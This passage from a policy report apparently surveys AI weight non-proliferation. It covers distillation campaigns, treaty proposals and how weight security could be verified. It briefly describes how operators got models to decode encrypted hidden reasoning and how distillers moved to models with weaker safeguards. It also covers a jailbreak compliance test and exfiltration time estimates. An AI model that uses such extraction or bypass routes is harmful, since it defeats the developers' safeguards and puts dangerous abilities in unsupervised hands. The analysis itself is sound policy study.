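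Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports from the company's own research that distillation can help a student model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if the training examples contain little about either. This is plausible because general reasoning helps with most tasks, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation.

Distillation mainly replaces part of post-training, so the student model still needs pre-training first. The largest campaign Anthropic has reported involved 151 million exchanges. If these averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would contain about 300 billion tokens, or 1% of the 30 trillion in the earlier example of a training run. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly expected measures against distillation to slow intermediate releases, and limits on computing to have more effect on new flagship models,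 according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

Anthropic also warns that the teacher's safeguards do not carry over to the student. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that in a 2025 American government test, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used common tricks to bypass safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The result fits Anthropic's warning, but DeepSeek may simply have put less work into safeguards.

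A control on the teacher's weights, such as entry 4E091 or China's draft, does not prevent any of this because it does not cover the teacher's answers. If the student's developer then publishes the student's weights, anyone can download a model with abilities that the teacher's developer sold only under supervision.

### The developers' allegations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), Anthropic told American lawmakers in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. Anthropic published still larger figures in September.

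| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Not all of these exchanges became training examples. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

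OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt in July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI sends customers this reasoning in encrypted form, and their software returns it with the next request. The operators copied encrypted blocks into a new conversation and asked a model to write out the reasoning they contained. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July but did not disclose how many succeeded. OpenAI attributed the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the company offered no hard evidence for this.

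Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation. This denial was about the source of K3's performance, so it does not directly address the later accusation that Moonshot harvested Claude's reasoning. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). DeepSeek and MiniMax had not replied to the February accusations when Fox News published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

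### What others have confirmed

Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, and some say so openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for the article in The Straits Times. One of them, a 2025 paper by Alibaba researchers, describes using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to prepare training material for smaller Qwen models. The documents do not show how many fake accounts anyone used.

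Independent researchers also confirmed that the method of extracting hidden reasoning worked. In early July they gave encrypted reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models to weaker models from the same companies, which wrote it out in plain text. The attacks stopped working after the researchers alerted the companies. Joachim Schaeffer, who researched this technique, told The Stack that the behaviour of some Chinese models was consistent with distillation, but that there was "no proof".

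The American government supported the accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI. The three agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

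The agencies also state that Moonshot used significant data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable came out in early June and was offline from 12 June to 1 July, and Moonshot published K3 on 16 July. Fable was therefore available for about three weeks at most before K3's release, which might be enough time for late post-training but not for much else. The only attempt to copy Fable's abilities that Anthropic describes is one that Z.ai abandoned.

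Some of the strongest evidence against Moonshot's denial comes from a single anonymous source with knowledge of its operations. The source told Reuters that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had become harder to get, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

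It is also unclear how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In February, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence described the gains from distillation as "substantial", but the company could not measure them precisely.

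### What companies can stop

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the training of competing models on their models' outputs, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. They enforce these rules by looking for suspicious patterns, blocking requests, closing accounts and sometimes demanding proof of identity. The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This could make the stolen data less useful, but customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers without knowing why.

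Closing an account achieves little if another is ready to replace it. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Uren describes a grey market that supplies foreign phone numbers, payment services and false identity documents, and recruits people in poor countries to pass identity checks in person. Its customers include students and programmers who just want to use Claude, and they often pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they save customers' conversations and sell them to developers for distillation. Once a reseller has saved a conversation, the teacher model's developer can't stop others from copying it, just as it can't recall leaked weights.

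Safeguards seem to have slowed some distillers. According to a source cited by The Business Times, they are part of the reason Z.ai missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5. But Anthropic reports that after failing to distill Fable, Z.ai's employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they considered the safeguards weaker. Protection therefore depends heavily on the least guarded of the capable models, although distilling a weaker model also limits what the new model can learn. Cooperation among a few companies matters more for preventing distillation than cooperation among nearly all states.

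Companies have begun to share information about distillation. Anthropic passes technical indicators to other developers, cloud companies and authorities, and OpenAI shared its findings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This is useful because distillers use some of the same suppliers. For example, some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

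However, competitors that jointly refuse customers may break antitrust law. The leading American developers have asked Congress for an exemption that would let them cooperate against distillation and other security threats. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it to developers that promise to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. The public would get these models in return for weaker competition rules, but distillers could also run them on their own machines and train new models on their outputs. The American agencies' list of models that Moonshot used already includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

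### From warnings to threats of sanctions

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, accused China of taking American developers' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". The US government promised to share information, help develop best practices and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Uren mocked the last promise because it committed the government only to exploring measures. The State Department then led an effort to alert other governments to the practice, according to Hindustan Times.

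American officials raised the complaint with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to an American official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and listings on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, for covert distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft. After the agencies' September advisory, China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*.

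As of early December 2026, the United States does not appear to have sanctioned or blacklisted any company for distillation. It had planned to put DeepSeek on the Entity List in June but held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the plan concerned DeepSeek's alleged help to China's military and intelligence services. The Commerce Department blacklisted Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, in November, but it cited a risk that Apex would divert advanced chips. Alibaba denies that Apex ever did so (Global Times, *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*).

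Chip controls may now put more pressure on the accused companies than the threats over distillation. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if November's rule on foreign data centres cuts off all its overseas computing. The US government has also considered requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. Such a rule would discourage some customers without anyone having to prove how a model was trained.

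### Which law does distillation break?

Distillation is not in itself illegal. A company that opens an account with OpenAI or Anthropic and trains a rival model on the answers it gets may breach its contract, but a company that buys saved conversations from a reseller may never have agreed to the developer's terms. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought conversations this way. Opening accounts with stolen credit cards is fraud, whatever the customer does with the answers.

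Trade secret law is a less certain remedy. A model's ordinary answers are hardly secret once customers have them, though its hidden reasoning might qualify because developers take steps to conceal it. American law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret but permits reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that collecting millions of insurance quotes with a bot could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single quote. A developer could make a similar argument against someone who collects millions of a model's answers. Copyright offers less help, because American law protects only works with a human author.

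Governments therefore disagree more about whether distillation counts as theft than about whether theft is wrong. Their interests also differ, like those of exporters and importers of copyrighted works. American companies own most of the leading closed models, so a strict rule against distillation would mainly protect their revenue. China has more to gain from cheap access. In January, eight of its agencies endorsed distillation as a way to spread AI through manufacturing, but they did not tell companies to distil American models.

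Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* calls the practice reverse-engineering, which is usually lawful under trade secret law. A carmaker may buy a rival's car and take it apart, and someone who distils a model likewise studies what a product does. The comparison works best for a customer who buys access honestly and has made no promise about how to use the answers. It is a poor defence for someone who opens thousands of accounts under false names.

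Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that the American developers also trained on other people's work, including pirated books and articles collected from websites. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training on books was fair use for Anthropic, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. By similar reasoning, learning from Claude's answers might be acceptable even if the way a company obtained them was not. American companies also distil Chinese models. Thinking Machines reportedly used Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data. Using Kimi did not require fake accounts, because Moonshot publishes the model's weights.

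The charge of hypocrisy weakens the American developers' complaint about lost revenue more than their warning about safety. But a developer that reaches the same hacking ability with its own data and publishes the model without safeguards creates the same danger as one that copied the ability from another model. A non-proliferation control would therefore have to cover models based on what they can do, whether or not they learned it from another model.

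## Proposed international agreements on weights

As of December 2026, no treaty appears to limit who may hold a model's weights. Several proposals would, but they differ in what states would have to promise, and some of these promises would be much easier to break in secret than others.

| A state promises to | What this can prevent | How others would learn of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the weights on its territory | Theft and leaks | Perhaps never, unless someone publishes the file |
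| Stop its developers from publishing dangerous weights | Deliberate release | Usually at once, because publication is public |
| Stop its developers from training models above a threshold | The creation of a dangerous file | By tracking chips and electricity |
| Hold the most capable weights jointly with other states | Use or release by one state alone | With difficulty, if a member has kept a copy |

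*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a non-proliferation plan in which governments would track AI chips much as they track the uranium and plutonium in weapons programmes, guard the weights of the most capable models like weapons secrets, and have developers build in safeguards against misuse. The plan aims to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers share this interest even while they compete, as the United States and the Soviet Union shared an interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The plan does not limit the models that the great powers train for themselves.

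*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a conditional safety treaty that would allow large training runs under supervision. A network of government AI safety institutes would audit models trained above a computing threshold, along with their developers' information security and management. The institutes could pause development if they found the risk unacceptable. States that disagree about how dangerous AI will become could still sign, because the pause takes effect only if the danger appears. But a state would lose the most from a failed audit when its model was most valuable, which would give its government a strong motive to dispute the result.

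### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think AI much smarter than humans could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty that would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades.

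Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. Other powerful states could join the council later, and a technical body would coordinate restrictions and inspections. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else did. Other countries would therefore have to accept the rules too, but the council would stay small so that it could change them quickly. A government outside the council might reasonably resent having to follow rules that so few countries control.

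The draft sorts new training runs by the number of computing operations they use.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 | Free |

The ban on training would start at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in the withdrawn American export entry and China's draft. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so a developer could not lawfully train a model like it again. People could keep using existing models.

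Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored facility than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Those chips were worth about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip ran continuously at 10^15 operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations and about a week to perform 10^22. The chip limit would therefore seriously hinder a secret training run above the upper threshold, but would hardly hinder one just above the lower threshold.

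Both thresholds lose force as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. A model that takes N operations today would take

N / 3^t

after t years. The thresholds are a factor of 100 apart, and 3^t reaches 100 after about 4.2 years. By then, a developer could build a model as capable as the smallest banned today without asking for approval. The draft would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions normally a bad idea but see no alternative, since otherwise governments might eventually have to monitor home computers.

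The draft does more to prevent a dangerous file from being made than to contain one that already exists. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model could cause a catastrophe just by being run, states would also have to control its use, with more intrusive measures. The chip limit would help a little, because sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, less than the 1.56 terabytes that Kimi K3 takes up. But newer chips have more memory relative to their speed, and a smaller model would run on the permitted chips.

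Only treaty members could own or operate chips and chip factories that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. States outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. Members would also have to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop outsiders. This goes further than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose first article only forbids nuclear-armed states from handing over weapons or helping others acquire them.

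Members would take an alleged breach to a dispute procedure, which is meant to prevent unnecessary "Protective Actions". They could respond with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans, and then with measures to disrupt the offender's project. A breach by China or the United States would be the hardest to handle, because the two are supposed to run the scheme together.

Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its lead under the treaty, that inspections could expose secrets, and that governments could abuse some of the new powers. They also concede that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist, and suggest starting with transparency measures.

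### Holding weights in common

States could instead build the most capable models together. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a "Multinational AGI Consortium", whose members would ban advanced AI development everywhere except in one secure shared laboratory and divide the benefits. Others call for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN is a better model for cooperation than for secrecy, because its founding convention requires it to make its results public.

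A shared laboratory could keep its weights encrypted and divide the key among its members. Under a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, each of n members receives a share, any k of them can rebuild the key, and fewer than k can learn nothing about it from their shares. For example, five states might hold shares, any three of which can unlock the file. If each state has an independent 1% chance of having its share stolen in a given year, the chance that at least three are stolen is about 0.001%. If each state held a full copy instead, the chance of at least one theft would be about 5%.

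Setting k at five would give every member a veto over the model's use, while setting it at two would let any two allies take the model for themselves. The method also protects the weights only while they are stored. Someone has to decrypt them to run the model, and whoever controls the machines it runs on may be able to copy them, so members would argue about where to put the data centre.

In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed joint custody of nuclear weapons technology, but the plan failed. An international authority would have owned or controlled dangerous nuclear materials and plants, and no state could have vetoed punishment for violations. The United States would have given up its own bombs only once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and tested one of its own in 1949. This disagreement would be worse for weights, because inspectors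 can watch a crew dismantle a bomb, but a state that deletes a file in front of them may have another copy.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 parties and has been in force since 1970. Its success makes it an attractive template for an agreement on weights, but the objects it controls have physical properties that help inspectors.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI models | Does it carry over? |
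|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce ingredient | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Large clusters of chips | Yes for training, less for use |
| Number of producers | Few | Few at the frontier | Yes, for now |
| Stocktaking | Inspectors weigh and seal material | A copied file leaves no gap | No |
| Theft | Yields a limited amount of material | Yields any number of copies | No |
| Peaceful use | Power and medicine need different equipment or fuel from a bomb | The same file can serve both purposes | Only in part |

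Nuclear controls have also failed to contain information. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology abroad. Libya bought drawings of a bomb but never built one, because it lacked the enriched uranium. It surrendered the drawings after abandoning its weapons programme in December 2003. Investigators later found electronic plans for a more compact bomb on computers belonging to the network's Swiss suppliers, and could not be sure who else had copies.

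Libya had nuclear weapon designs but lacked the enriched uranium to build a bomb. Similarly, someone who copied the weights of one of the largest models could lack the chips to run it. A model that runs on a laptop has no comparable physical constraint, unless its misuse requires laboratory materials.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), by Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, draws lessons for AI from five security arrangements. They include the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the START treaties, under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's long-range missiles, submarines and bombers. These weapons are large and easy to count. The agency had a harder task. Before 1991 it mostly visited sites that governments had declared, and it missed much of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. States agreed on wider inspection powers in 1997, but each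 had to accept them separately.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors. They confirmed in 2023 that members had destroyed all declared stockpiles, although Syria had used chemical weapons after joining. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers exports of conventional arms and dual-use goods, has no inspectors.

The remaining case, the Biological Weapons Convention, is the closest parallel to an agreement on weights, because a laboratory can grow a large stock of germs from a stolen sample and much of the equipment has peaceful uses. The convention took effect in 1975 without a system of inspection, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining. Most other states seem to have complied, but many considered germs unreliable weapons, a view few governments hold of AI.

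The lessons of these cases apply best to limits on AI chips and large training runs. A promise to store weights securely needs a way to detect undeclared copies, a problem none of the five arrangements had to solve. Publication can be detected without inspectors, as when Alibaba posts a model, though a government could deny responsibility for an anonymous upload.

### Joining and complying

A state has reason to join if membership is worth more than staying out. Let M be the value of what members receive, S the penalties that a state avoids by joining, and R what it gives up in sales, military options and security costs. Joining pays when

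M + S > R.

In the earlier example of twenty states, a haven that earned 15 from selling restricted files needed more than 7 in rewards and avoided penalties.

A member must then prefer compliance to secret cheating. Let G be its gain if it cheats undetected, L its loss if others catch it, and d the chance that they do. Cheating has a negative expected value when dL > (1 − d)G, or

d > G / (G + L).

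If a state would gain 20 from cheating undetected and lose 60 if caught, a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If a secret model would bring a military advantage worth 200 and the loss stayed at 60, the chance would have to exceed 77%. The state must also believe in advance that the penalty will be imposed. Even a state that would rather comply may cheat if it expects its rival to cheat.

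Trade sanctions raise the cost of staying out of an agreement. The threat of losing market access had this effect for copyright under TRIPS. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that had not joined, and every United Nations member eventually did. But industry could replace those chemicals at a tolerable cost. North Korea withdrew from the NPT in 2003 and tested six nuclear bombs between 2006 and 2017 despite sanctions.

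Withholding chips may also weaken the threat over time, because it encourages the target to make its own chips and so have less need to buy them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips as they tried to build a domestic supply, though he thought they were probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

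The corresponding reward is shared access, much as the NPT promised the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up the bomb. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, warn that this kind of bargain can spread the danger. They cite the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s, in which some of the technology shared and staff trained ended up in weapons programmes.

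Their objection is strong if the reward is a weights file, because a member keeps the file even if it later breaks the agreement. Access through a server avoids this, since the host can cut off a member that breaks the agreement. But that power makes the reward less valuable to a government that remembers how the US government withdrew Anthropic's models in June. Hosting the model in several regions would reassure members, but it would also create more places from which the model could leak. Members could also distil the model through any of the servers.

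For the great powers, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on a harsher threat, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state seems close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with espionage and cyberattacks and possibly ending with strikes on data centres. They argue that the great powers are already in this situation.

Sabotage can interrupt training, but it does little about weights that have already been copied elsewhere. Threatening sabotage also requires rivals to see into one another's projects, which is hard to reconcile with guarding weights like weapons secrets. A state that misjudges a rival's progress might attack an ordinary data centre, and a nuclear-armed victim might retaliate. To avoid such mistakes, states might tolerate one another's spies, but spies who can see a project may also be able to steal its weights.

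### What three kinds of state would give up

The same treaty would cost countries very different amounts.

| Promise | Leading exporter of closed models | Leading exporter of open models | State with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure weights | Little, since its companies already guard them | Little for published models, more for new closed ones | Little, unless it profits as a haven |
| Not publish dangerous weights | Some open releases | A way to win users | Free models it can run itself |
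| Not train above a threshold | Its lead | Its chance to overtake the leader | Almost nothing |
| Hold weights jointly | Exclusive control | Some independence, in return for access | Little, if it receives a fair share |

The United States, the leading exporter of closed models, has the most to gain from rules on security and publication, which would protect its companies' sales as well as the public. It would lose the most from a training threshold. At the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report from the same day that he said both he and President Xi wanted regulations. He may favour national rules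 while opposing international ones.

China has used open models to win users abroad. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says openness has earned Chinese developers trust and worldwide adoption but cost them some revenue. In a July speech, Xi called for open source but also for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and control.

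Developments since then have reduced what China would give up by agreeing not to publish the most dangerous models. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Tencent and Moonshot AI released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities after the October proposal to ban exports of certain hacking tools. Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. However, Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons, and the planned automatic licences for open-source exports are evidence against a shift away from open release. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson who cited the risk that non-state actors could misuse models to attack critical infrastructure. The American non-proliferation proposals have a similar purpose.

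A treaty that restricted only the publication of weights would favour the United States, while a training threshold would probably favour China, because the United States is ahead and would be stopped first. A treaty could combine the two, but each government would then have to accept the part it likes least.

A country that exports neither kind of model would lose little by accepting a training threshold it could not reach, but it would lose more from a rule on publication. The Daily Jagran reports that Xi has offered developing countries help with AI and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. A treaty would have to offer something better, perhaps guaranteed access to hosted models and help with cyber defence. The threat of losing access to chips could make such a country sign, but its officials might then do little to enforce the rules.

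### Would China or the United States comply?

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. China is behind in the most capable models and in chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, they write, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed it. They compare such cheating with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements.

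They also consider meaningful verification almost impossible, since the same model can draft a legal brief or write fraudulent emails without any visible change in a country's stock of equipment. That is a good reason to doubt a treaty on how people use models, but a weaker objection to limits on training, which Scher and colleagues think inspectors can check because frontier models need thousands of expensive chips. The objection to secure storage rules falls somewhere in between, because inspectors could miss undeclared copies.

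The Soviet record supports the sceptics on biological weapons, where nobody could inspect, but less so on START, under which both sides dismantled weapons and admitted each other's inspectors for years. China's record is mixed. It joined the NPT in 1992, but American officials later found that a Chinese company had sold Pakistan magnets for uranium centrifuges. China afterwards tightened its nuclear export rules and joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004.

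China also has reasons to doubt the United States, which left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. American courts can enforce a treaty only while the country remains a party and has the necessary laws, and a new president may withdraw. An American government that believed China was cheating would also face pressure to train models in secret.

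The argument for expecting compliance is based on self-interest. Both governments gain from keeping dangerous models from criminals, but neither gains in the same way from giving up a military lead. They therefore seem more likely to comply with a narrow rule against publishing certain models than with a halt to training, and compliance with the narrow rule is also easier to monitor. Dodge and Hochberg's warning applies most strongly where the potential gain from cheating is large and the evidence is easy to hide.

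### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and China have begun to talk about AI, but there is no public sign that they have negotiated over weights. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue. Bessent then spoke of a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Such a protocol might cover stolen or published weights, but it could also mean screening the customers of closed models.

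China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during recent trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At their Washington summit, which ended the next day, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the talks. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

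On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the November talks were still due, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

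Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's account of the meeting does not mention weights. The dialogue met once in September, before the summit that gave it its American name. It is unclear whether it has met since, as neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December.

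Former American officials argued in July that talks would at least show Washington more of China's progress and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that even the incident channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to pass on.

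Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes the consultant George Chen, who expects progress to be easier on farm trade than on AI or chip controls.

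## Checking where weights are held and run

An inspector at a uranium plant can weigh the material going in and coming out, and investigate if any is missing. Nuclear inspectors also count centrifuges and look for traces of fissile material, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). But no measurement can show that a government holds only the copies of a model that it has declared, because making another uses up no material. Enriching uranium also scatters particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds no obvious equivalent for AI.

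Proposals for verification therefore rely on things that inspectors can observe.

| What they check | What an inspector would observe | A false alarm | A missed breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody at declared sites | Locks, cameras, access records and the list of people who can reach the weights | A technician replaces a disk and forgets to record it | An employee copied the file before inspections began |
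| Data leaving a site | A sealed device that limits or counts outgoing data | A customer orders an unusually large batch of answers | Someone carries out a disk |
| Encrypted weights | Signed reports of each chip's identity and software | A routine update changes a chip's report | Someone extracts a key and decrypts one copy |
| Chips | Serial numbers, locations, power use and records of work | A missing chip is away for repair | Chips in an undeclared building run the model |

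False alarms matter because the response may be expensive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site more closely, and demand a temporary shutdown only in extreme cases. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues is stricter, and would require chips to be switched off whenever inspectors could not verify how the chips were being used.

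### Guarded sites

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND Corporation, defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professionals looking for easy targets, and level 3 organised criminals and insiders. Level 4 should stop the ordinary operations of leading intelligence services, and level 5 should stop their top-priority operations.

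A task force that includes security staff from AI developers has begun turning level 5 into a standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building and on a network with no outside connection. Computers there would run only code that the developer had tested and signed, and two people would have to approve critical operations.

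The task force wants developers to be able to reach RAND's level 5 by 2028 or 2029, which implies that none had done so when the draft appeared in March 2026. Anthropic's security standard of May 2025 aimed to stop criminal groups but left sophisticated state attackers out of scope. No leading developer appears to have published an outside inspector's finding on which level it meets.

Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of weight security as medium, meaning it still needs significant work before use. Some of that work is slow, such as constructing shielded buildings and persuading chipmakers to change their designs. Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

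Guards and locks can keep thieves out, but they don't stop the government that controls a site from making another copy of the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore calls for security that another country can verify, including security against insiders. Scher and Thiergart consider this worth the effort because keeping a model's weights at a few closely watched sites may be the only chance to monitor every use of the model.

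### Limiting what leaves

If only 10 gigabytes of data can leave a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes over its network, whatever method they use. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) describes this as the basis for outflow limits. A device on the outgoing connection can enforce one without distinguishing stolen weights from ordinary answers. The time needed to send a file, in seconds, is

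8 × size in bytes / speed in bits per second.

Transferring two terabytes out takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit a second and about 185 days at one megabit a second. The slower transfer time is close to the six- or seven-month lead that closed models had over open models on Epoch AI's cyber index. If that lead holds, a thief might do as well by waiting for an open model of similar ability.

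The theft would take 185 days if the thief used the whole connection, needed every byte and had no other way to get the data out. If the thief must share the connection with customers, it takes longer. If ten sites hold the same model and the thief can take a different tenth from each, it takes 18.5 days. The 2025 edition of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites preliminary work suggesting that a thief could also compress the weights to about one bit each, then retrain the model to recover some of the lost quality. For two trillion weights, this compression would cut the time to 23 days.

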